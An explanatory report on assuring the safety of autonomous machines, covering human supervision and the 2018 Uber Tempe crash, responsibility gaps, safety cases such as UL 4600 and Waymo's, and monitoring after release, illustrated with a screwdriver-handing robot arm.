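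To reduce injuries from one in 100,000 handovers to one in a million, the supervisor would have to prevent nine in ten. Engineers could stage dangerous approaches with a dummy, and if he stopped the arm 30 times in a row, they could be 95% confident that he catches at least 90% of them when he expects a test. People who expect a test pay attention, so the engineers would have to make the staged dangers as rare as the real ones to measure how he performs on an ordinary day. At one danger in 100,000 handovers, 30 dangers would take three million handovers, and the factory hired him to avoid a test that long.

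Supervisors sometimes succeed at every step, as the pilot of the Boeing 777 from Perth did by disengaging the autopilot. At Warsaw, however, the Airbus pilots had no controls that could override the software.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the times below.

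| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Carried on |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Carried on |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | Carried on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Carried on |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Carried on |
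| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | Could no longer steer around it, and held off braking for a second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

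The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The engineers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

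Uber's software delayed hard braking because the company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or by braking very abruptly, the software waited one second. During that time it checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make an impact less severe.

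Volvo's own emergency braking was also off. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

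Uber relied on the operator to cover these weaknesses. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it.

An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres away, and from there the operator had a clear view along a lit road. The NTSB estimates that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. A rough calculation gives 2.7 seconds. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, full braking on that road would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, so the car could have travelled the other 53 metres before she had to brake.

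The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were the drug-impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

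Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one. Other developers, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019).

This operator had completed three weeks of training, travelled the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and received an award for her performance. Her record would have looked good in a safety case, but it did not show whether she was watching the road.

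### Why attention fades

The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop properly checking a system that rarely fails. The research it cites found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is weaker when the task is simple. People are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so making a machine more reliable may make its supervisor less effective.

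For example, a robot arm might come too close to a person once in 1,000 handovers, and a supervisor might catch 90% of these approaches, so one in 10,000 handovers goes wrong. If engineers improve the arm so that it comes too close a tenth as often, but the supervisor now catches only half of its mistakes, one in 20,000 goes wrong. Handovers then go wrong only half as often as before, and engineers who reused the 90% measured with the older arm would overestimate the workplace's safety.

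The length of each glance matters as well as the total time spent looking away. In the last three minutes or so before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. If an operator has only 2 seconds to respond effectively to a danger, one who looks away for seven separate one-second glances in a minute will always see the road for part of those 2 seconds. One who looks away once for seven seconds will miss all of them if the danger appears during the first 5 seconds of the glance, which gives a chance of 5 in 60, or about 8%. Both operators look away for seven seconds in total, so an employer who recorded only the total would treat the two patterns as equally safe.

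Uber's records also include a successful takeover about 19 minutes before the crash. The system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. At 44 mph, a car travels 59 metres in that time. This was one response by one person with no reported emergency, so engineers cannot base a design on it, and she might have reacted faster to an obvious danger. But the alert before the crash came when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian, which was too late for anyone to react.

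The same report contains some evidence in favour of supervision. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Apart from the fatal crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Since the software was poor at predicting where pedestrians would cross, and operators routinely met jaywalkers, attentive operators probably prevented some collisions. NTSB gives no count of these, so the report does not show how much operators contributed to the cars' safety record.

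Employers can also make the supervisor's job easier. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 mph. At that speed, an operator who first sees a pedestrian 74 metres ahead has about 6 seconds before she must brake, instead of 2.7. Uber also changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and no longer delays emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, without help from the operator.

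### When a wrong choice looks reasonable

A person supervising programmed automation can compare the machine's movements with its known path. If a guided vehicle leaves the line on the factory floor, anyone nearby can see that something is wrong and stop it without knowing the cause.

An autonomous system has no fixed path, so a supervisor cannot spot a fault by watching for a departure from it. If the robot arm swings wide of the worker, it may be avoiding her elbow or starting a detour that will turn the blade towards her, and the two movements can look the same at first. The supervisor has to predict what the arm will do next, which even its engineers cannot always do.

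A supervisor who waits to see whether the machine will act correctly loses time he needs to intervene. For example, a car that normally brakes for pedestrians by slowing 3 metres per second every second needs about 64 metres to stop from 44 mph, compared with 21 metres under the hardest braking. A supervisor who expects it to brake as usual has no clear sign of failure until it is 64 metres from the pedestrian and still not slowing. He then has 43 metres, or 2.2 seconds, to notice the failure and hit the brake. If the car normally slows by 5 metres per second every second, he has only 0.9 seconds. He could brake earlier whenever he is in doubt, but he would then be doing much of the driving himself.

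The car in Tempe, for example, had started to slow slightly before the impact because its route included a right turn at the next junction. An operator watching the road could have mistaken the slowing for a response to the pedestrian.

Medical advice can be even harder to check, because a wrong recommendation may fall within the range of normal practice. Doctors disagree about how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give a patient with sepsis, so unusual advice from the AI Clinician is not obviously a mistake. Burton and colleagues point out that the software saves a doctor little effort if she works out her own answer before approving its advice. But if she approves the advice without doing so, the software is more than an adviser, and the safety case can no longer rely on her as a check.

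Burton and McDermid treat conflicting decisions by a driver and an automated car as failures of the whole system. Such conflicts can arise even if every component works, because the car's model of the situation may not match the driver's understanding of it. The Tempe crash involved a related problem, because the operator was relying on the software to drive, although Uber had designed it to leave emergencies to her.

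### One operator for several machines

A remote operator can supervise machines in several places, which saves money but makes every step harder, from noticing a problem to acting on it. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) discusses operators on shore who each oversee several automated ships. These operators may lose their seafaring skills, have poor awareness of each ship's situation, become overloaded and feel displaced from their work.

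Overload could soon become a problem as an operator supervises more machines. If each machine needs help for 3 minutes in every hour, it occupies the operator 5% of the time. When one machine needs help, the chance that at least one of the others already does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of machines.

| Machines per operator | Chance that another machine already needs help |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
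| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 62% |

With ten machines, the operator is needed for an average of only 30 minutes in each hour, but more than a third of the calls for help would come when another machine already needed it. The calculation assumes that the machines need help independently, but one storm or faulty software update could affect many at once.

The operator also has to notice the problem on one of several screens unless the machine asks for help. In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected only after the car had begun to drag the pedestrian. The connection may also be slow or fail. Participants in the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe concluded that the assurance case for a nuclear inspection robot must specify how the robot handles failures without human intervention. Remote supervision can help with problems that leave the operator time to respond, such as a blocked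 route, but engineers still need separate evidence that the machine can handle more urgent ones.

### The machine and the people around it

How well a supervisor performs depends on staffing, training, working hours and what other work the employer assigns. The colleague beside the robot arm may also have to refill the rack and answer the telephone. If his bonus depends on output, he may hesitate to press the stop button. Engineers who test only the arm and the button would miss these problems, so they have to assure the machine together with the people and the organisation around it.

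Developers seldom study people as part of the system, judging by York's review of 22 demonstrator projects supported by its Assuring Autonomy programme. Seven projects were in health and social care, four involved road vehicles, three were maritime, and the rest were in fields such as manufacturing, aviation and farming. In the review, Preston and colleagues looked at where the projects had studied people in this way and where doing so would have helped. Only one project applied a method for understanding the wider work system.

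That project adapted an AI platform from Copenhagen for the Welsh ambulance service. Its researchers observed and interviewed people, then analysed six parts of the system: the people, their tasks, their tools and technology, the organisation, the physical surroundings and the external environment. They used the results to recommend how the service should use the AI. In this approach, a staffing change is a change to the system, even if the software stays the same. Uber's removal of the second operator, for example, should have reopened the safety case.

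Other projects considered people more narrowly. One trained a neural network to predict how and how quickly a driver would take over, so that an automated car could allow for a driver who was busy with something else. The project called its framework human-centred, but Preston and colleagues disagree because it focused on the driver and the software rather than the wider system. A project on fruit-picking robots listed hazards and scored their severity, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had considered the whole system, so it may have missed some hazards.

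The review is better evidence of what researchers leave out than of how much harm this causes. Preston and colleagues judged the projects afterwards, partly to support a new assurance framework they want to develop, and did not measure whether projects that studied the work system produced safer machines. The projects were also research demonstrators, and a company preparing a product for sale might study its users more thoroughly. But they came from a programme devoted to assuring autonomy, so one might expect the researchers to have been more careful than usual.

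### Who is to blame?

Burton and colleagues argue that keeping a person in charge often does not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. They apply two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle. The person must have had relevant control over the action, and must have known enough about the action and its likely consequences. If none of the maker, the operator and the user meets both conditions, there is a responsibility gap, which means that someone helped to cause the harm but nobody deserves the blame for it.

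With a conventional machine, engineers or users usually meet the conditions, because the machine's behaviour more directly reflects what people intended and they can mostly understand how it works. With an autonomous system, the semantic gap means that even the designers may not have intended or foreseen a decision, and the supervisor may know less than they do. Someone behind the wheel who has 0.9 seconds to realise that the car will not brake has little real control.

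The operator in Tempe is not a clear example of the gap, because she could have watched the road, Uber's rules forbade using a phone, and an attentive person would probably have had time to respond. Burton and colleagues say that negligent ignorance is no excuse. That would apply to an operator who did not know what was ahead because she was looking at a screen, and to a company that could have checked its recordings but rarely did. If she had been watching and had mistaken the car's slowing for a response to the pedestrian, it would have been much harder to blame her fairly.

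A law or contract can assign responsibility in advance by making the manufacturer, or the company that operates the machine, pay for any harm it causes, whatever they knew or controlled at the time. English law already treats employers similarly. A company usually has to compensate people its drivers injure through careless driving at work, even if the company itself did nothing wrong.

Burton and colleagues explain that this rule stops working when a machine replaces the driver. The rule makes an employer liable for a legal wrong committed by an employee, but a machine cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. The victim may then have to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective, which is difficult when nobody can explain the machine's decision. Burton and colleagues want the law to be neutral about technology, so that a business does not escape liability by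 replacing an employee with a machine.

Assigning liability in advance is a good way to decide who should pay. It also gives the companies that choose the software and the staffing a reason to improve them. But it does not make anyone morally to blame for a decision they could neither foresee nor control, and a promise of compensation is not evidence that the machine is safe.

Burton and colleagues propose narrowing the moral gap by having designers settle hard cases before release. A team with technical, practical and legal knowledge would consider situations such as crossing a solid line to avoid an obstacle, compare its judgements with its wider principles, and revise either until they agree. The designers would then have chosen the behaviour deliberately and could fairly be held responsible for it. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this covers only harm resulting from the design,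 and that the team would need firm limits to finish in a reasonable time. The method also cannot help with situations the team did not think to discuss.

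## What must be shown before release, and rechecked afterwards?

Before the arm that hands out screwdrivers goes into a factory, its engineers measure its stopping distances, score its detector and send a dummy's hand towards it several hundred thousand times. None of these results is enough on its own to decide whether the arm can start work. Somebody has to weigh them together and decide, then decide again when the software, the bench or the people around the arm change.

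### From a checklist to an argument

An inspector can approve a milling machine largely by working through a checklist that covers its enclosure and door switch. Milling machines are similar enough that the people who wrote the checklist could foresee most of what matters, and two inspectors using it will usually agree.

A checklist is less useful for an autonomous machine because it covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. A robot arm could meet every rule on stopping distance and force and still turn a blade towards a worker if no rule mentioned blades. The writers could add a rule about blades, but the next robot might carry a soldering iron, and another might work beside someone in a wheelchair, whose head is level with its gripper.

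Engineers therefore have to argue that each machine is safe in the particular place where it will work. UL 4600, an American standard for machines that operate without human supervision, takes this approach. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and assess a safety argument for an autonomous vehicle. According to UL, the manufacturer must argue credibly that the vehicle will detect and classify the relevant objects, but the standard does not prescribe a type of sensor.

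Koopman (2021) gives a small example. The claim is that a car avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres out of their way. He divides this into smaller claims: the car detects pedestrians, steers around those it detects, and stops if it cannot steer around them. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence from tests, analysis or simulation.

This freedom makes the verdict less certain. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address but sets no pass or fail criteria. McDermid and colleagues also find that general frameworks for autonomous systems mostly lack objective criteria for judging compliance. Two competent assessors can therefore read the same case for the robot arm and disagree about whether the evidence is enough, whereas inspectors who disagree about a milling machine's guard can measure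 it.

### A short safety case for the arm

The engineers have to state the use and the place in their main claim, which is that the arm is acceptably safe for handing screwdrivers up to 25 centimetres long to one trained adult at this bench, in normal indoor light. They argue that the arm could injure her by hitting her on its way to the handover zone, by cutting her, or by pressing too hard during the handover. They then have to show that they have controlled each danger, and that the controls don't depend on conditions that may change unnoticed.

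| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the bench and its users is good enough | Recordings of 10,000 handovers, which workers and engineers reviewed | About 0.3% of handovers still involve a new kind of situation |
| Outside the handover zone, the arm stops before it can hit her | Stopping times with the heaviest tool, and 300,000 staged approaches without a miss | A dummy cannot reproduce every posture |
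| The blade points away from her | A separate function checks the wrist angle during every movement | The check needs to know where the nearest part of her body is |
| Contact in the handover zone is too gentle to injure her | Force measurements with every screwdriver in the rack | Nobody has measured tools from outside the rack |
| If conditions change, the arm stops handing out tools | Tests with a covered camera, an open maintenance panel and a second person at the bench | The arm responds only to changes that a sensor can detect |

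The sub-claim about stopping relies on the 300,000 staged approaches, which are enough for a target of one collision in a million handovers only if the planner sends the arm too close in at most one handover in ten. The engineers have to write this assumption into the case so that somebody can check it once the arm is in use.

Suppose a reviewer objects to the speed assumed for the worker's hand. The engineers used the standard's figure of 2 metres per second, but one of the recordings shows the worker snatching at a falling bolt at 3 metres per second. In the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to stop, her hand would cover 0.9 rather than 0.6 metres, so the required separation rises from 0.8 to 1.1 metres.

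The engineers have to account for her snatching at things, even though she rarely does it, because the target is one collision in a million handovers. They can do so by halving the arm's speed outside the handover zone, from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second. With the same brakes, the arm then stops in 0.2 seconds, during which her hand covers 0.6 metres and the arm just under 0.04. With the same 0.1 metres for measurement errors, the total is 0.74 metres, so the existing separation of 0.8 metres is enough. This holds for hands moving at up to about 3.3 metres per second, and the engineers add that figure to the known limits.

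The slower arm takes 6 seconds instead of 3 to move 1.5 metres, which adds 25 minutes over 500 handovers. The engineers also have to enforce the new speed outside the planner and repeat the five weeks of staged approaches with a faster dummy.

### Arguing against one's own machine

A team writing a safety case is trying to reach a particular conclusion, so it is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming safety cases, calls this a natural concern. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually see the case only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. By then the company may have bought the motors and promised a delivery date, so a reviewer who wants a slower arm will meet resistance.

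Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have the same problem, because safety cases have become prominent in their safety policies too (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning and lists overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority among the other biases that may affect it.

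Waymo tries to counter the bias through the layout of its safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes a table in which each row holds part of the argument. It has columns for the context, argument and evidence, and also for limitations and counter-arguments. In the counter-arguments column, the writers have to state a clear alternative to their approach and explain why they rejected it.

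The limitations column can keep readers from thinking a good result covers more than it does. In one of Waymo's test programmes, for example, engineers compare how well the company's software avoids collisions with how well a model driver called NIEON does. As Favarò and colleagues explain, the programme covers only conflicts that another road user starts, and only a car in full working order. It also gives weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. A reader who saw only the score might take it as evidence about dangerous situations that Waymo's own car creates.

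Favarò and colleagues adopted these columns partly in response to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She has criticised safety cases for being done after the fact, and has argued that the tree diagrams engineers often use for them encourage confirmation bias. Waymo writes its arguments in ordinary language instead of drawing trees, but Favarò and colleagues accept that the criticism may also apply to their tables.

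Under *Assurance 2.0*, engineers search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate, and document them along with the replies. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives two examples that apply to almost any safety case: the team has left out a hazard, or personal bias has affected its work.

Engineers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false. This is useful because one uncontrolled serious danger is enough to refute a safety case, which has to show that the team has controlled them all. Someone trying to prove that the arm is unsafe might notice that the worker sometimes crouches to pick up a box of washers. If the laser scanner scans across the bench at chest height, she could stand up directly under the arm without the monitor detecting her. The team would then have to add a sensor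 or keep the arm away from where she crouches.

*Assurance 2.0* warns that excessive conservatism is also a problem, because it produces long-winded cases full of unnecessary evidence and may even lead people to reject good systems. There is no accepted way to calculate how many answered objections are enough, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes this as a research topic. In many situations, engineers instead judge that the remaining doubts are no longer significant.

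Waymo's counter-argument column records alternatives that the company rejected, so a team could fill it with weak ones and dismiss them all. A better sign that the process works is a list of objections that led the company to change the vehicle or withdraw a claim, as the reviewer's objection led to a slower arm. Waymo's 2023 paper contains no such list, but Favarò and colleagues present it as an account of methods, not as the safety case itself.

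### What UL 4600 and York's BIG argument add

A team that chooses how to argue that its own machine is safe may overlook a subject, and UL 4600 mainly guards against that. The standard provides lists of prompts, but the lists are not exhaustive, and meeting its requirements may not be enough to ensure safety. It also requires some specific documents, such as a hazard log. According to UL, assessors focus on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed.

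A well-formed case can still be wrong about the machine. Favarò and colleagues point out that the quality of the argument does not establish whether an automated car is good or bad. An assessor could find that the arm's case has a claim, evidence and limits for every topic, and still not know that the worker crouches. But the assessor would notice if the case had nothing on maintenance, which safety engineers who think mainly about normal operation may neglect.

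UL has also revised the prompts as experience has accumulated. In the third edition, it added examples for self-driving lorries, a more precise definition of one type of safety indicator, and requirements for what a vehicle does after an incident. The post-incident requirements are directly relevant to the Cruise car that stopped on top of a pedestrian in October 2023 and then drove on.

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and without anyone expecting to intervene, so it leaves out cars whose drivers have to watch the road. McDermid and colleagues think such shared control may carry higher risks than full automation, and they would rather base the evidence required on risk than on the level of autonomy. For carmakers, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines the standard with ISO 5083, which covers the safety of automated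 driving systems. According to the paper, the older standards for malfunctions and functional insufficiencies are inadequate by themselves for cars from Level 3 upwards, including those with a person ready to take over.

In March 2025, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published a broader scheme, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. According to the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025), it addresses safety at the technical and sociotechnical levels (the latter covers the machine together with the people and organisations around it) and shows how to put the whole argument together.

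By that measure, the arm's five sub-claims are too narrow. They cover the machine and its bench, but not whether the factory pays a bonus that tempts workers to disable the monitor, or whether the night shift has a technician who can measure the brakes. McDermid and colleagues had already described a process for judging whether an autonomous system is acceptable in its social setting. The process considers benefits, harms, human autonomy, fairness and transparency. For the arm, a team might ask questions that a collision rate for the whole workforce can't settle, such as whether left-handed workers run a higher risk than right-handed ones, or whether managers could use the recordings of handovers to rank employees by speed.

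### Supplement or rethink?

McDermid and colleagues believe that the established principles of safety engineering still apply to autonomous systems. Engineers must still search for single points of failure, for example, and remove them or reduce their effects. SACE, York's method for whole autonomous systems, follows the safety life cycle of an existing guideline for developing aircraft. Engineers extend its analysis of failures to include mistakes such as misclassifying an object.

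A group of American researchers reached a different conclusion after a series of workshops in 2019 and 2020. In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) called for "a major re-think" of assurance. They argued that merely repurposing existing practices will not be enough, because autonomous systems are more complex than any that engineers have established ways of building confidence in.

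Formal methods are mathematical techniques that engineers use to prove that a design has certain properties. Researchers have developed them for decades, but according to Topcu and colleagues, they have had limited effect on the assurance of autonomous systems. These systems work in partly unknown surroundings, contain learned components, and share decisions with people at awkward moments. Their workshop report also describes the lack of clear, usable requirements as a significant bottleneck, since engineers can't prove that a machine meets an unwritten requirement.

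The two groups disagree less than the word "re-think" suggests. McDermid and colleagues also want to reconsider one of the field's oldest models, in which a fault, such as a broken wire, causes an error inside the system, which then causes a failure that people can observe. The model fits a stuck door switch, but it fits less well when an arm misses a blue glove although nothing has broken. Topcu and colleagues object to reusing old practices without developing new ones, which McDermid and colleagues do not propose.

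The supplementers have more practical applications to support their position. Engineers have applied AMLAS to the emergency brake for pedestrians, whose team had no part in developing the method, and to software that detects wildfires from a satellite. Firefighters' safety may depend on that software's estimates of a fire's size and location. Neither project shows that the resulting system has fewer accidents. Topcu and colleagues recommended a network of research institutes to develop new principles but did not offer a replacement method, so a company planning to release a robot the following year could not have followed their advice directly.

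The conventional structure still works well for the arm. The engineers identify hazards, write requirements, calculate a stopping distance and put an independent device between the planner and the worker. But much of the conventional evidence, such as code reviews and test coverage, does not work for a trained network. "Supplement" therefore fairly describes what the safety case needs, though the evidence for learned components needs something closer to a rethink.

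### Evidence without understanding

A team can collect all the evidence its method requires and still not understand how its machine might hurt someone. Robin Bloomfield, an assurance specialist at City St George's, University of London, warns in *Understanding* (2026) that safety cases are in danger of becoming exercises in producing documents. He points out that "collecting evidence is not the same as achieving understanding" and argues that safety cases were originally meant to demonstrate and communicate an understanding of the risks.

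Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that piling up claims even undermines confidence in the overall judgement. If the case needs every claim to be true, confidence in the whole falls as uncertain claims are added. A team that is 95% sure of each of the arm's five sub-claims can be only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% sure of them all, assuming that its chances of being wrong about each are independent. With 50 claims, even 99% confidence in each gives 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%. Real claims often share evidence and support one another, so these figures may be too low, but working out how the claims do so takes the kind of understanding that Bloomfield wants.

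AI tools may make the problem worse. One could write a consistent, fluent case for the arm overnight, and reviewers might mistake fluency for insight. In a related weakness that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand a complicated thing until someone asks them to explain it step by step. The factory manager might confidently sign the arm's case but be unable to say whether the camera or the laser scanner stops the arm. He would then see no danger in a shelf that blocks the scanner's view.

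Bloomfield proposes two additions to a safety case. In an Understanding Basis, a team argues that it understands the system well enough for the decision at hand. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each participant writes down their own understanding so that others can challenge it. The manager might write that the scanner stops the arm, that the separation assumes hands no faster than 3.3 metres per second, and that he would shut the arm down if either assumption failed. A colleague could test him by asking what would happen if someone moved the rack.

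The proposal is work in progress, and Bloomfield offers only initial ideas for testing whether it helps. Companies could treat the statements as a formality and copy them from the previous year. Still, the questions take almost no effort to ask, and it is hard to defend letting people who cannot explain a risk accept it on behalf of others.

### Who approves the release?

Waymo decides internally whether to release new software. In a presentation, Trent Victor of Waymo describes how people from many parts of the company review each release before it goes to the whole fleet. They compare its performance with targets the company set beforehand and make a recommendation to a safety board, which gives the final approval. Setting the targets first is another guard against bias, because a team that has already seen a disappointing score may find reasons to accept it.

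Favarò and colleagues write that, besides driving, Waymo reviews whether the organisation is ready, including its field operations, its monitoring and its ability to respond to events as they happen. If a release misses its targets, Waymo holds it back while engineers investigate. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it had published its twelve acceptance criteria and an account of who makes the decisions, and claimed to be the first company in its industry to disclose this much.

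Certified safety experts who did not develop Waymo's methods write its safety case. The owners of each method check that it describes their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This division of labour is sensible, but all the reviewers in the 2023 account work for Waymo. Even if they are independent of the team whose work they review, they are not independent of the company, which wants to expand.

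American law, rather than the company, sets the standard of safety. A vehicle on public roads must present no unreasonable risk, a test that Favarò and colleagues trace to the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety. In 2021 Waymo proposed to the US Department of Transportation that regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases. Self-certification would make companies write down their reasoning, which a regulator or court could examine after an accident. But it would not by itself require anyone outside the company to read the safety case before the car is on the road.

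McDermid and colleagues see an urgent need for agreement among regulators of autonomous systems. They warn that separate local rules will add cost and complexity for both developers and regulators. A company that sells the same arm in several places might have to present the same stopping times and staged approaches in a different form for each authority. That would leave its engineers less time to look for cases like the crouching worker.

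### Why evidence expires

A safety case describes a particular machine in particular surroundings, and both will change. In their workshop report, Topcu and colleagues concluded that assurance is never "once and for all", because an argument is useful only in the context it was written for. Open surroundings change, sometimes abruptly, and may include people who try to make the machine fail. Topcu and colleagues therefore ask engineers to state exactly what an assurance argument guarantees and how sensitive that guarantee is to changes in the context.

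Each change to the arm's workplace undermines different parts of its case:

| Change | What it may invalidate | What the engineers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| They retrain the detector | The assumption about how often the planner comes too close | Repeat the detector's tests and count the monitor's interventions |
| The factory buys 30-centimetre screwdrivers | The separation distance, the blade check and the force measurements | Recalculate the distance from the longer tip and repeat the measurements |
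| A second worker shares the bench | The description of the bench and the tests of the monitor | Write new scenarios and stage approaches from both sides |
| A technician replaces the brakes | The stopping times | Measure them again |
| Somebody moves a shelf | The monitor's view of the worker | Check what the scanner can now detect |

Engineers can limit rechecking to the claims a change affects only if they recorded which evidence supports which claim. Otherwise they have to recheck everything after each change, or guess. Changes that involve no engineer are the most likely to go unnoticed. A purchasing clerk who orders longer screwdrivers has no reason to think the order affects a safety case, so the factory needs a rule that someone who knows the safety case reviews such orders.

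A better score after a software update can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old detector missed the worker's hand in 100 of 100,000 test images, and the retrained one misses it in 80. If the old detector handled 30 of those 80 images correctly, the update has fixed 50 failures and introduced 30. If most of the new failures involve left hands in blue gloves, a left-handed worker who wears them is now in more danger, even though the total number of misses has fallen by a fifth.

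Waymo therefore sets acceptance criteria for both overall rates and the car's behaviour in individual events because, as Favarò and colleagues explain, a combined figure may hide poor performance in a single scenario. For the arm, the engineers might require both a lower overall miss rate and no new failures on a test set of especially dangerous images. They would have to add new images to the set regularly, or they would gradually tune the detector to it.

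Machines that learn while they work are even harder to show safe, because after the first day they no longer behave exactly as they did when engineers tested them. For example, the arm might adjust how long it waits before letting go of a screwdriver, according to how each worker takes it. If it adjusts after each of its 500 handovers a day, its behaviour changes slightly 500 times a day. Engineers can manage this by limiting the wait to between half a second and three seconds, enforcing those limits outside the learning software, and testing the arm at both limits and at several points between them.

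If the arm retrains its whole detector every night, the engineers have no such range to test, and they could not repeat five weeks of staged approaches before morning. They could let the arm collect images during the day but hold back each retrained detector until it had passed the same review as any other release. The arm would then improve more slowly, but they would always know which version their evidence applied to. McDermid and colleagues say that keeping an autonomous system safe throughout its life is one of the issues that still need work.

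### Monitoring after release

Before release, a safety case is partly a prediction. Favarò and colleagues expect high confidence in measures such as crash rates only after years of operation, so engineers need earlier signs that the prediction is going wrong. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, from leading ones, which can reveal a problem before anybody is hurt, such as the number of pedestrians that a single sensor failed to detect.

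As Koopman explains, these indicators monitor whether the claims in the safety case still hold. The arm's case assumes that the planner comes too close in no more than one handover in ten, or 50 of the day's 500. Suppose the monitor intervenes 75 times on the day after an update. If the true rate were still one in ten, the daily count would typically vary by about seven around 50, so chance would almost never produce 75. At the new rate, the expected collision rate is one in about 670,000 handovers, up from one in a million. Engineers who relied on collisions to reveal the change would wait more than three and a half years for the first one, on average.

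An indicator is useful only if somebody acts on it, so the team should decide before release how many interventions will stop the arm. Waymo sets its targets before it has the results for the same reason. Otherwise an engineer who finds 75 interventions may decide that the lens was dusty and wait another week. That may be true, but Bloomfield warns of the impulse to force unfamiliar events into familiar explanations, and links disasters to people dismissing the unprecedented as impossible. The engineer should clean the lens and check whether the count falls before handing the arm back to the workers.

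Indicators also miss dangers that the case left out. The count of interventions includes only approaches that the scanner detected, so it would stay at 50 however often the worker stood up underneath the arm. The factory also needs reports from workers, because a worker will remember a near miss that no sensor recorded. It has to make reporting easy and act on the reports, or workers will stop making them.

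### Widening the operating domain in stages

Companies can limit the harm from a wrong prediction by starting small. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo expands gradually, judging each deployment for a specific vehicle, way of running the service, operating domain and scale. The company uses data from each stage in the review for the next.

Suppose the arm injures someone once in every 10,000 handovers, a hundred times the rate its makers believe, and that they need two days after the first injury to recognise the problem and shut down every arm. If they had installed 100 arms at once, making 50,000 handovers a day, the arms would injure about five people a day, or ten more before the shutdown. With a single arm, the expected number of further injuries is 0.1. The first worker is injured in either case, so starting small cannot replace the evidence the engineers need before release.

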